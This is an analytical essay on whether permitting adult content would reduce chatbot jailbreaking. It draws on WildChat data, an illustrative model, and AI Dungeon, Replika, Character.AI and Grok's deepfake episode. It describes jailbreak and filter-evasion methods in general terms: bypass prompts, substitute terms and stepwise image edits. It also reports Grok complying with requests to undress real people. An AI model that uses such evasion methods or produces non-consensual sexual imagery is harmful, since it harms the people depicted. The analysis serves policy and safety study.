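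Lawful adult content also excludes some sexual material about real people. One popular character was a K-pop star who appears as the user's flirtatious boss, and a sexual version of that story would not qualify. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual images of people without their consent, quotes an anonymous user who wanted realistic images of people they knew. Another user referred them to an existing guide and told them to replace the celebrity's photographs with those of the girl they wanted. No adult mode would serve either user. Most of the role-play by customers of the hijacked chatbots may have been lawful, but some of it involved child sexual abuse.

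None of these sources shows what fraction of sexual jailbreaks falls into each group. The banned fraction may be higher among jailbreaks than among sexual requests in general, because if a chatbot will write a mild love scene when asked, the people who still need a jailbreak are more likely to want something extreme. Overblocking has the opposite effect, since a filter that blocks a kiss leads people with tame requests to jailbreak. Which effect is stronger must depend on how strict the service is.

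### Why there is no defensible range

In WildChat, which provides the only direct count, the three sexual prompts made up 66% of the recorded uses. An adult mode that covered a quarter of what those users wanted could have served about 16% of the uses, and one that covered nine-tenths could have served about 59%. The published data don't show which estimate is closer, and the true figure could fall outside that range because nobody knows how often people used the general-purpose prompts for sexual content.

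Even a precise figure for WildChat would be hard to apply to ChatGPT or any other large service today. The logs end in May 2024, and the count covers only seven prompts. The site may also have been especially attractive to people who wanted erotica, because it was free and they had no account to lose. Any range for current chatbots would therefore be a guess.

Sexual jailbreaking is more than a marginal habit, but it accounts for only part of all jailbreaking. Hundreds of people on one fairly small site pasted in prompts made for erotica, thousands of times in total. However, the prompt with the most users was a general one, and many people in the UK survey said they wanted information. So even an adult mode that worked perfectly would leave a lot of jailbreaking in place.

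A provider could narrow the range before launching an adult mode by having reviewers examine a random sample of jailbreak attempts, including failed ones. The reviewers would record what each person wanted and whether the proposed mode would allow it. The provider would need to report the results both per attempt and per user, since the two figures differed by 20 percentage points in WildChat.

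## Whether those users would stop jailbreaking

A provider that had taken such a sample would know how many jailbreaks were for content an adult mode could provide, but not how many would stop. Some users would refuse the age check, and some would keep jailbreaking anyway. The mode might also lead people to try jailbreaks they otherwise wouldn't.

### A simple model

A short formula shows how these effects combine. Attempts after the change, as a share of attempts before it, equal

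1 − *s* × *c* × *v* + *n*

As before, *s* is the share of attempts that seek lawful adult content, *c* is the share of those that the mode covers, and *n* is the number of new attempts the mode provokes, as a share of the old total. The share of covered attempts that come from people who will verify their age, *v*, replaces *w*, the share that users would actually give up. This substitution favors the claim because it assumes that everyone who verifies stops jailbreaking for this material.

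The numbers below are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate for a real chatbot.

| Invented case | *s* | *c* | *v* | *n* | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| The model refuses a third of the scenes it should write | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 88% |
| Everyone verifies | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 64% |
| The mode provokes new attempts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 100% |

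In the starting case, 60% of jailbreak attempts seek lawful adult content, the mode covers 60% of those, and half of the relevant users verify. Jailbreaking then falls by only 18%. Even if everyone verified, nearly two-thirds of it would remain, because the mode covers only 36% of all attempts.

The shares are of attempts, not people, so the effect depends on how many attempts the verifying users make. If half the people would verify but they made only a quarter of the covered attempts, *v* would be 0.25 and jailbreaking would fall by 9%.

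In the last row, new attempts would have to equal 18% of all the old ones. This is plausible because an adult mode could have far more users than there were people jailbreaking before. Suppose people made 10,000 jailbreak attempts a month under the old rule, and the mode attracts 100,000 regular users. Then 1,800 new attempts a month would cancel the gain, which is less than one for every fifty users.

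### What the mode would cover

OpenAI's planned mode would have produced only text, so it would have done nothing for the many people who wanted pictures. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion was popular early on partly because it made customised pornography easy to create. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, allowed mature content when it launched because its founders saw "a lot of interest" in it. A text-only mode might cover most lawful requests on a chatbot that people use mainly for writing, but *c* would be close to zero for an image generator.

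Excluding some themes would lower *c* further. Kieserman and colleagues found that many people use Character.AI for intimate role-play with plots like those of romantic fiction, and that a substantial number of these characters involve violence or unequal power. The user might play the assistant of a domineering boss. A provider writing rules for an adult mode would have to decide whether to allow a story in which a heroine falls in love with her kidnapper. If it banned every story with coercion, it would ban some lawful and evidently popular fiction, and people who wanted that fiction would have as much reason to jailbreak as before.

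The model may also refuse what the policy allows. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story, has a "Mature" setting that players can turn on by confirming they are over 18. Latitude, the company behind the game, says on its help page *What are the AI Safety Settings?* that some models still occasionally decline to continue a story at this setting. It blames "censored training data" and tells players trying again usually works. So players sometimes have to work around a refusal even to get content the company wants them to have.

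### What it costs to jailbreak and to verify

An adult who wants a forbidden sex scene can jailbreak the model, which takes some time, may fail and may put their account at risk. With an adult mode, they could verify their age instead. That might mean showing an identity document or scanning their face, and it could link their legal name to sexual material. Someone who can jailbreak the model in a few minutes may well prefer to keep doing so.

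There don't seem to be any published timings of jailbreaks for erotica, but two sets of tests give an idea of how hard they are. In October 2025, days after Altman's announcement, Max Woolf, who runs the blog minimaxir, asked six models directly for erotica. Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek Chat V3 wrote it. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused.

Woolf then tried two bypasses. The weaker one failed against all the models that had refused. The stronger one worked on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not every time, and failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. Woolf ran these tests through the developer interface, so people using the ordinary apps might get different results.

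Haiku's resistance didn't last. Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026) reports that the news site TechCrunch tested several older Claude models in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 complied immediately in all ten direct tests. A bypass found by an independent researcher in Britain, which Bianews judged to take almost no skill, worked on Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 but not on the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

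Users don't have to move to the newer models, though. When Dubach (2026) checked in November, Anthropic still offered Opus 4.6 as a legacy model, with an earliest possible retirement date of February 5, 2027. Anyone who wants erotica from Claude can therefore choose the version that is easiest to jailbreak, at least through the developer interface. As long as older models remain available, how hard Claude is to jailbreak depends on the weakest model offered rather than the newest.

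On these results, jailbreaking is a better option than verification for someone who wants a single scene. The choice is closer for someone who wants many, because people verify once but may have to jailbreak each time. Suppose a user minds the trouble and worry of an age check as much as losing an hour, and each bypass takes three minutes. Verification is then the better option after 20 bypasses. In WildChat, the people who used the most popular sexual prompt did so 18 times each on average, just under that number. Jailbreaking is quicker when the user can paste in a prompt that already works, which takes only seconds, but providers sometimes block a known prompt, and the user then has to find another.

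If this reasoning is right, the heaviest users have the most to gain from verifying. That would support the claim, since they make most of the attempts. But people with hundreds of explicit chats could reasonably be the least willing to verify, because they may fear exposure. In April 2021 a security researcher found, for the second time, a flaw that let anyone read AI Dungeon players' private stories in bulk. The researcher's account, reposted as Symmetrical Data Security's *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), compares obtaining the stories to hacking an adult website and says the potential for blackmail is the same. Attaching verified names to such stories would make a leak worse. Whether heavy users would be willing to verify is a question for the evidence on age checks.

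Users may care more about quality than convenience. Woolf thought the erotica that GPT-5-mini produced was very bad. A jailbreak gets past a refusal, but it can't give a model a skill it didn't learn in training. If a provider trained a model to write good love scenes, some people would verify their age just to get better writing than a jailbreak of the old model could produce.

### Permitted routes that already exist

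People who wanted AI erotica could already get it without a jailbreak. DeepSeek and Grok wrote it when simply asked, and Grok became even more permissive. According to O'Brien, the researcher Zilan Qian estimated in October 2025 that about 29 million people actively used chatbots designed for romance or sex. That figure excludes people who use ordinary chatbots for those purposes.

Some chatbots will write erotica, so it's unclear why people who want only that would jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude instead. Some may not know about the other chatbots. Others may prefer a particular model's writing or have a long history with it, and an adult mode on the service they already use would suit them. But some people enjoy jailbreaking itself. Woolf found Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals so indignant that they gave people more reason to try to jailbreak it, "just to see what happens". If Haiku started writing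 erotica, someone with that curiosity would probably try to jailbreak it on another subject.

The people most willing to use a permitted route have had plenty of time to leave strict chatbots. According to Bianews, Anthropic reported in 2025 that adult and romantic role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude. That figure may be low partly because people who want such role-play go elsewhere. Those who still jailbreak a strict chatbot could then be harder to persuade to use a permitted route than people who want AI erotica in general.

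An adult mode would also attract users of the companion services, who could only raise ChatGPT's count, by adding to *n*.

Illegal sex-chat services that run on hijacked cloud accounts also complicate the comparison. To study them, researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to their own Amazon cloud account, and one of these services was running on it within minutes, according to Krebs on Security. The operator used common jailbreaks so that customers could chat without doing any jailbreaking themselves. An adult mode is no use to such an operator, who pays nothing for the model and resells access to it. It might win over some of the customers, and the operator would then send fewer jailbreaks. But the drop would occur at the company whose models the operator had been using, which might not be the company that launched the mode.

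### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, which both tightened and loosened its rules on sexual content, is the best-documented case of a service changing such rules. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched the game in December 2019. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that OpenAI supplied the language models and gave Latitude early access to a more powerful one in the summer of 2020. Players who turned off a "safe mode" could write sexual stories without a jailbreak.

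The researcher who found the flaw in April 2021 used it to collect the stories that players had begun over four days. After removing copies and keeping at most five stories per player, the researcher had 188,000 left. In about 31% of these, the player had typed at least one word that has only a sexual meaning. Also counting words that are sexual in some contexts raised the share to 46%.

Symmetrical Data Security calls these figures lower bounds, because the word lists were incomplete and the count ignored text written by the AI. But a single listed word was enough to count an adventure as explicit, even a long one with only one crude joke. Steven Adler wrote in his essay about Altman's promise, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". If Adler was referring to this analysis, his wording makes it sound as though the researcher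 had judged whole conversations.

The 31% shows that a permitted route to adult content can be very popular when users can open it with one switch. It does not measure how many players would have shown an identity document, or how many would have jailbroken a stricter game. The service already allowed adult content, yet some players still sought content that no provider would permit. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that OpenAI's monitoring found some players had typed words that led the game to write sex scenes involving children.

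OpenAI demanded action. By its own account in *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude had to choose between using OpenAI's filters, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence, and building its own very quickly. Latitude built its own filter and switched it on in late April 2021 without warning players.

The new filter was meant to catch only sexual content involving minors, but it often misfired. One player triggered it by mentioning an eight-year-old laptop. Another had a story flagged after swearing in a scene about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, according to Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag seemed correct, they might look through the player's other stories.

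Players protested, and many cancelled their subscriptions. AI Dungeon's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, dropped to 2.6, according to Utah Business, a regional magazine. Some players also looked for an alternative. NovelAI, a rival that planned to use an open model outside OpenAI's control, gained more than 6,000 members on its chat server within days, before it had released even a test version. Some of those members may have kept playing AI Dungeon, and 6,000 is a small number beside the million players the game had attracted in its first six weeks.

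These figures don't measure jailbreaking. Players soon worked out which subjects set off the filter, and some probably used that knowledge to get around it, but nobody seems to have counted how many. The visible reactions were players complaining and leaving. Someone who leaves a service when it tightens its rules is no longer jailbreaking it, so loosening the rules again can't reduce that person's jailbreaking.

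In August 2021, Latitude stopped manually reviewing private stories. It also agreed with OpenAI that it would send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to one of its own models instead of blocking them. This resembled an adult mode, since players were allowed to get lawful sexual content, but Techdirt notes that play on Latitude's models was slower. Players who preferred OpenAI's model therefore still had a reason to word scenes to avoid the filter. A provider that puts adult content on an inferior model can expect its users to have the same temptation.

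The rules are now much looser. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the company doesn't moderate private stories or penalise players who run into the remaining limits, which mainly concern the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude wrote in 2023 that players "rarely have issues with our filters". This is the closest thing to evidence that loosening the rules reduced jailbreaking, but it is about complaints, and a player who is satisfied with the filters may still try to get past the one that remains. Because Latitude never has people review those cases, it probably doesn't know how often this happens.

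AI Dungeon also shows how hard it would be to measure *n*. The model sometimes introduced sexual content that the player had not asked for. Community members found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude later found more in OpenAI's underlying model. Latitude admits that it banned some players for text they hadn't written. A provider that measured jailbreaking by counting forbidden outputs would have included these players, even though they had not steered the story there. An adult mode could cause the same miscount if its model tended to push permitted scenes too far.

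### Replika

Replika, a companion app in which each user has a single customised bot, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Fabes reports that users flooded Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal, and that the moderators of one forum shared suicide prevention resources. The company's chief executive later acknowledged that for these users "your Replika changed, its personality was gone". Within weeks the company began partially restoring the feature.

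The quick reversal might have shown whether people used fewer workarounds once the feature returned, but the published accounts describe how users felt and include no count of attempts to get past the restriction.

One permitted source of erotica may not replace another. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, its users could have found sexual text elsewhere, but many were mourning a particular character they had talked to for months. People who have used workarounds to create a lover on ChatGPT may feel the same way. They would probably welcome an adult mode that let them keep the character. If the mode ran on a new model that wrote differently, some would keep jailbreaking the old version for as long as that worked.

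Other users had wanted less sexual content all along. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 reviews of Replika posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They narrowed these to 35,105 negative reviews and found 800 that complained of unwanted sexual behaviour by the bot. In 177 of those, users reported that it persisted. The reviews cover the months before and after both rule changes, but the study was about harassment and sorted the complaints by theme, so its figures can't show how either change affected jailbreaking.

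The findings affect how a provider should design an adult mode, because some of these users were arguing with a bot to make it stop producing adult content. If the mode brought adult content into everyone's conversations, users who didn't want it would have to argue with the model too, and a count of jailbreaks would miss those arguments. Users would therefore need to turn the mode on themselves and be able to turn it off.

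### Character.AI

Of the three services, Character.AI provides the clearest link between tighter rules and jailbreaking, because its users shared workarounds on Reddit as well as complaints. The link is hard to quantify because, although users reported that the filters became stricter, there is no single well-documented date for comparing workarounds before and after. Kieserman and colleagues collected their data from April to July 2025, and included posts from each forum's creation until seven months before collection. Their data therefore predate the ban on under-18s that Character.AI announced in October 2025, and can't be used to tell whether the teenagers who lost access moved to other services, lied about their age or gave up.

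Character.AI also seems to have enforced its rules unevenly. A basic keyword check blocks slurs and profanity when people create characters, but Kieserman and colleagues found and reported a character described as a paedophile, and the company had not removed it several months later. This check is separate from the filter on conversations, but users see both. If a service blocks a cuddle in conversation but leaves that character online, its users may conclude that the rules have little to do with harm and feel less reluctant to break them.

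### Whether loosening would do the reverse

Tighter restrictions seem to have led to more workarounds on Character.AI, and to protest and departures on AI Dungeon. O'Brien reports that engagement dropped on Civitai after it blocked users from making fake images of real people in 2025. Loosening restrictions would probably have the opposite effects to some extent, since a person who used a workaround only to get a kiss past a filter wouldn't need one if the filter allowed it. Such people are the most likely to stop jailbreaking, provided they don't have to show an identity document for something so mild.

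But a provider could serve many of these users without an adult mode by fixing the overblocking for everyone. Beyond that, an adult mode would affect only people who want more explicit material, and there are reasons to expect that effect to be smaller than the backlash against tightening.

Tighter restrictions automatically affected everyone who used the feature, but an adult mode changes nothing for a user until they complete an age check. The AI Dungeon and Replika cases don't show how people respond when they must prove their age to get adult content, because AI Dungeon players only had to confirm that they were adults and Replika users could wait for erotic role-play to return.

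Most users don't need a jailbreak until a filter tightens, and finding the first one takes effort. Those who have found one still know where the prompts are after the filter loosens. If the adult mode blocks a scene or requires a face scan, they can easily go back to the old method. So the number of people who know how to jailbreak could stay high even while they do it less often.

AI Dungeon and Replika had also allowed sexual content before they restricted it. When they loosened their rules, they restored something existing users already knew they wanted. ChatGPT has always banned explicit stories, so an adult mode would bring in people who had never tried AI erotica, and some of them would test the mode's limits. This makes *n* a bigger concern for ChatGPT than it was for either service.

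To give up jailbreaking, a user also has to believe that the permission will last. AI Dungeon players wrote private stories, then found that the rules had changed and staff were reading them. OpenAI promised ChatGPT users erotica and then shelved it. After that, someone with a working jailbreak might verify their age for the next adult mode but keep the jailbreak in case the company changes its mind again.

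## What happened with Grok's permissive modes

Grok comes closer to a real test than any of those three services. It is a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* describes it as the only mainstream language model marketed as sexually permissive. xAI loosened its limits on sexual content in the summer of 2025, then tightened them that October and again in January 2026 after users flooded Musk's social network X with sexualised pictures of real people. Nobody seems to have counted jailbreaks before and after any of these changes, but there is plenty of evidence about what people asked for.

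### What xAI allowed

In July 2025 xAI added "companions" to Grok, animated characters users could talk to. The best known was Ani, an anime-style young woman with an NSFW mode that showed her in lingerie. Musk announced the companions for paying SuperGrok subscribers, but *Elon Musk’s AI bot adds a ridiculous anime companion with ‘NSFW’ mode* reported being able to talk to them on a free account. Euronews (2025) described an "affection system" in which the user's choices could earn a heart or a blush. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI company is releasing a new version of its chatbot* reported that repeated interaction unlocked sexual content.

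A "spicy" setting for images and video followed in August. According to The Verge, the setting made nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift in its first month, without anyone asking for nudity. Users therefore didn't need a jailbreak to get non-consensual intimate imagery.

Musk later said that in the US, with the NSFW settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. In practice, Grok's output went well beyond that. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Wired reporters who reviewed output from Grok's app and website, including a cache of about 1,200 links, and found sexual videos far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X.

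Grok's age checks were weak. Euronews reported Grok's statement that the NSFW version of Ani required an explicit command and age authentication. But Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 and reported in *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) that the app only asked new users for their age and the website didn't ask at all. Some users also found that Ani stayed active in the app's kids mode.

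With such a weak gate, adults who wanted a sex scene did not have to show a passport or scan their face, so *v*, the share of covered attempts that come from people willing to verify, should have been close to 1. If permitting adult content reduces jailbreaking anywhere, it should therefore have done so with Grok.

xAI had been preparing its staff for the change since the spring. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a waiver that asked workers on the "human data" team, who help shape Grok's responses, to accept exposure to sexual and disturbing material. The company had originally told several teams to skip such material, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it, but by the summer it had changed this instruction. Workers then heard users' sexual conversations with Grok, including some that people had held with the chatbot in their Teslas. Some workers told Business Insider (2025) that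 they had come across AI-generated CSAM. These accounts don't say how common it was, but they show that xAI's permissive turn had not confined requests to what adults may lawfully have.

### The tightening of October 2025

xAI began to reverse course in mid-October. It didn't explain the change, so PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, pieced it together from users' posts. By one user's account, almost anything went until October 15. For the next twelve days explicit results were a matter of luck, and then the filter began rejecting even cartoon breasts. The new limits arrived in waves, and one user who had been wondering what everyone was complaining about lost access a few hours later.

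People left bad reviews in the app stores, and some posted possible workarounds. This supports the claim that permitting adult content reduces jailbreaking, since people who had been allowed to make it started looking for ways around the rules once that permission ended.

PiunikaWeb does not report how many people did this or whether the workarounds succeeded. The complaints also centred on explicit content made from uploaded images. Some of those images must have shown invented characters or the users themselves, but others were presumably photographs of people who did not know they were being used this way. An adult mode would not allow that use either.

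The filter caught some people who had not asked for sexual content. Users reported that the model still tended to produce it. When given a photograph of two people sitting side by side and asked for a normal video, it showed them kissing. As with AI Dungeon, a count of forbidden outputs would include some from people who had not tried to jailbreak the model.

### The surge around New Year

Users were asking Grok to undress real people before it had any permissive modes. A worker on the image generator told the Washington Post that they had often encountered such requests since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one person's recollection, but a June post on X about the problem, which drew more than 27 million views, also points to an early start.

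In December, xAI built its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result in public. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports, using data from an analytics company, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days that followed, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

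To estimate how many of the images were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000. For a third count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the research group AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini model to describe 20,000 images requested by about 8,500 users.

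| Who counted | Images sampled from | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% | none given |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million |

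The counts differ mainly because the Center included men and children and treated people in swimwear as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw figures behind the Center's estimate, 12,995 images out of 20,000.

The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less precise, because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. Bouchaud's sample contained 30 images of young women or girls, some very young, in minimal attire.

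Common Sense Media, citing Bloomberg, gives a widely repeated figure of nearly 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* gives about 6,700 in 24 hours. The hourly version fits the other evidence far better, since 1.8 million images in nine days is more than 8,000 an hour.

None of these counts measured whether the people pictured had consented. Indicator noticed that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures, which is lawful in many places. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to somebody else's post, so most requests probably weren't for users' own pictures.

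### Misuse that needed no jailbreak

In most of the cases Bouchaud documented, people typed plain instructions to put a woman in a bikini or change her pose, and Grok did it. This was misuse but not jailbreaking. Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes produce unexpected results, but these requests involved no such hacking.

This makes jailbreak counts a misleading measure of a permissive system, because a provider can always reduce jailbreaking by failing to enforce its rules. Someone who wants to undress a photograph of a colleague has to trick a strict image generator, but at the end of 2025 they could just ask Grok. If that person switched to Grok, jailbreaking fell by one attempt, but the colleague was no better off.

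Some people were actually jailbreaking Grok. Emanuel Maiberg, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, had spent a couple of years following a Telegram group whose members look for ways around the safeguards of AI image generators. Pixel Envy, which quotes Maiberg's article, says they use these methods mostly to harass and abuse women. Based on the methods he saw there, Maiberg expected Grok's problem to "get a lot worse before it gets better".

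Grok already let users generate nudes of invented women, but the group's members kept working to get around its limits because they wanted nudes of real women they could name. This counts against the idea that permitting adult content makes jailbreaking pointless. Indicator quotes one Telegram user who complained that too many people were using Grok openly under girls' posts, which would "destroy grok fakes", and who wanted the practice kept to private groups.

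### The restrictions and the regulators

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, but 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* found the paywall "pretty leaky". The following week, X said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images wherever local law forbids them, as Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported for PBS NewsHour.

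The number of images and the sexualised share both dropped sharply after the paywall. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal attire in under 10% of the images from January 13 and 14, down from about half. Some of the fall may have been a fad fading, as Indicator had predicted. Still, the timing suggests that restricting the tool reduced sexualised images, which half a year of permitted adult content had not done.

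Users also found new ways around the restrictions. On January 15, Common Sense Media's testers could still get revealing deepfakes from a free account. The organization reported that users were getting past the limits with less overt prompts and with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and the website kept producing sexual content in private. In June, a Wired investigation found explicit deepfakes of prominent women still on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the ones Wired found.

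Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines banned the chatbot in January, and regulators in Britain, Canada, California and the European Union opened investigations. The British and EU investigations are still open. In October, Ofcom, the British regulator, narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, such as intimate image abuse and CSAM (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes open age-gated pornography on X, but this problem was separate from Grok and X had fixed it.

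The European Commission is examining whether X broke the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it has published, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X's discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with keeping them off the platform or checking their age, measures that would not protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded.

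### What people still got after the restrictions

The most careful study of Grok's images covers the weeks after X imposed its limits. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, published in November 2026, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27. Ten research accounts checked Grok's replies page at random times and saved the most recent exchanges, which gave a roughly random sample. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041 of those.

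Qwen3.5, an open model, flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok supplied it. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations that could be analysed. Excluding the 57 confirmed conversations in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the rate to 2.94%.

This 3% isn't comparable with the 65% from early January, because the January counts were based only on how a picture looked, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request and a real person. They had no data from before the restrictions, so they can't say whether the rate rose or fell. The two AI Forensics measurements are the better guide to the change.

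Users often made their requests in small steps. About 60% of the confirmed conversations involved making clothes more revealing, and 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Some users attached a picture of a costume and asked Grok to transfer it to the person. A filter that looks for sexual words will miss that, because neither the text nor the picture is necessarily objectionable until Grok combines them. Whether these requests count as jailbreaks depends on the user's intent, since someone working in small steps may be trying to get past a filter or may just be adjusting a picture until it looks right.

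Fontana and colleagues did not try to separate jailbreaks from other misuse. Grok complied in all 1,526 conversations they confirmed, and an unknown share of those were jailbreaks. They mention an earlier audit of 43 incidents that identified substitute terms people used to evade Grok's safeguards, so the share is not zero. The analysis did not include conversations in which Grok refused and made no image, so it can't show how many people tried and failed.

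A small number of people accounted for much of the abuse. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked for images, and nine of them produced a fifth of the cases, roughly 34 each. X could have removed that fifth from the sample by suspending nine accounts, though their owners could have opened new ones. In WildChat, a few heavy users similarly accounted for many of the sexual text prompts, but permitting such content might have satisfied them.

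### A prompt that worked on both ChatGPT and Grok

In July 2026 the security company Mindgard found that a jailbreak it had used to get graphic sexual and violent images out of ChatGPT also worked on Grok. The prompt was simple and never explicitly asked for such content, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. When Axios tried it, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed and supplied a video of the prompt working.

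Mindgard's finding is too limited to show that Grok's more permissive rules made no difference. Mindgard reported no success rates, so Grok could have been far easier or far harder to break than ChatGPT. Some of what Mindgard got from Grok may also have been allowed. Grok's terms of service include a warning about sexual and violent output, and Musk had said that some nudity of fictional adults was allowed. If a picture fell within those limits, the prompt that produced it was not a jailbreak on Grok, even though it was one on ChatGPT.

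The finding shows that a technique can carry over from one service to another. A method someone learns for getting nude images from ChatGPT may also work on Grok, where it could be used for worse purposes. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, thought the same technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people. This gives some support to the idea, raised on OpenAI's forum, that people seeking lawful material learn methods that have other uses. But the people in this case were professional testers, and nobody has traced ordinary users moving from lawful material to those other uses.

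### Why Grok doesn't settle the question

Grok's history shows that permitting some adult content does not end demand for forbidden content. The Telegram group kept working, and users kept asking for images of real people after X had banned such images. But the claim that permitting adult content reduces jailbreaking is about adults who jailbreak to get lawful content, and no one measured whether they jailbroke less once Grok would write a sex scene on request.

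Grok's permissive modes may well have reduced jailbreaking. Grok wrote erotica when minimaxir asked for it in October 2025, so a person who wanted that had no reason to trick it. Some of any reduction would be reclassification, because requests that would otherwise need a jailbreak are allowed. Finding out whether people who used to jailbreak ChatGPT for erotica moved to Grok and stopped jailbreaking would take data from both companies.

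The Grok scandal is weak evidence about whether permitting adult content for verified adults reduces jailbreaking, because it involved images, while OpenAI had planned to permit only text. The images also showed real people. A text-only mode can't produce undressed versions of someone's photograph, although people can still use it to write sexual stories about someone they know.

The surge is also hard to blame on the permissive modes. The companions and the spicy setting had been available for months when it began, and requests to undress people predated both. The number of images jumped when xAI put a free editing tool inside X and the network's owner joined in. Fontana and colleagues point out that making a picture on X also published it. Users could copy a request they had just seen work and humiliate the person in front of everyone reading the thread, an audience that a private chat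 lacks. Many of these users had probably never tried to jailbreak anything.

xAI was also badly placed to enforce whatever rules it had. Two people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that its AI safety team, which was meant to prevent major harms, had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Safety staff at X had trouble even finding out which xAI team to contact. A company that permitted the same content with a larger team and working filters might have had a much milder winter. Indicator notes, on the other hand, that people had also used OpenAI's and Google's stricter chatbots to make sexualised images of real people, so a stricter policy doesn't prevent this either.

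Because the age checks were weak, adults could use the permissive modes with almost no effort, but so could teenagers, whom a stricter service would have turned away and perhaps pushed towards workarounds. Grok's experience provides no evidence of how many adults a face scan would have put off.

Outsiders are unlikely to learn from Grok's data whether its permissive modes reduced jailbreaking. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for access under a Digital Services Act provision for researchers who study systemic risks. X declined, so they could collect only Grok's public posts. Someone writing erotica with Grok would normally do it in the app or on the website, where only xAI can see whether they are still using jailbreaks.

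## Whether safeguards would be freed for more serious harms

Even if an adult mode reduced jailbreaking because people who wanted erotica no longer needed a trick to get it, the provider's protection against weapons or child abuse would not automatically improve. It might improve if reviewers had fewer irrelevant cases to read, if the provider saved money it could spend on that protection, or if fewer jailbreak techniques circulated for dangerous people to copy.

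### Fewer irrelevant cases

A hypothetical provider detects 10,000 attempts to get around its rules in a month. Of these, 6,000 are for lawful adult content, 100 are for something seriously harmful, and the rest are pranks, experiments and requests for other banned material. Its reviewers have time to read 500, picked at random.

| Adult-content attempts that stop | Attempts left | Serious share | Serious cases among 500 |
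|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1% | 5 |
| 30% | 8,200 | 1.2% | 6 |
| All | 4,000 | 2.5% | 12 or 13 |

The reviewers would find more than twice as many serious cases for the same work if all the adult-content attempts stopped, but only about one more serious case if 30% stopped. New attempts prompted by the mode could cancel that smaller gain.

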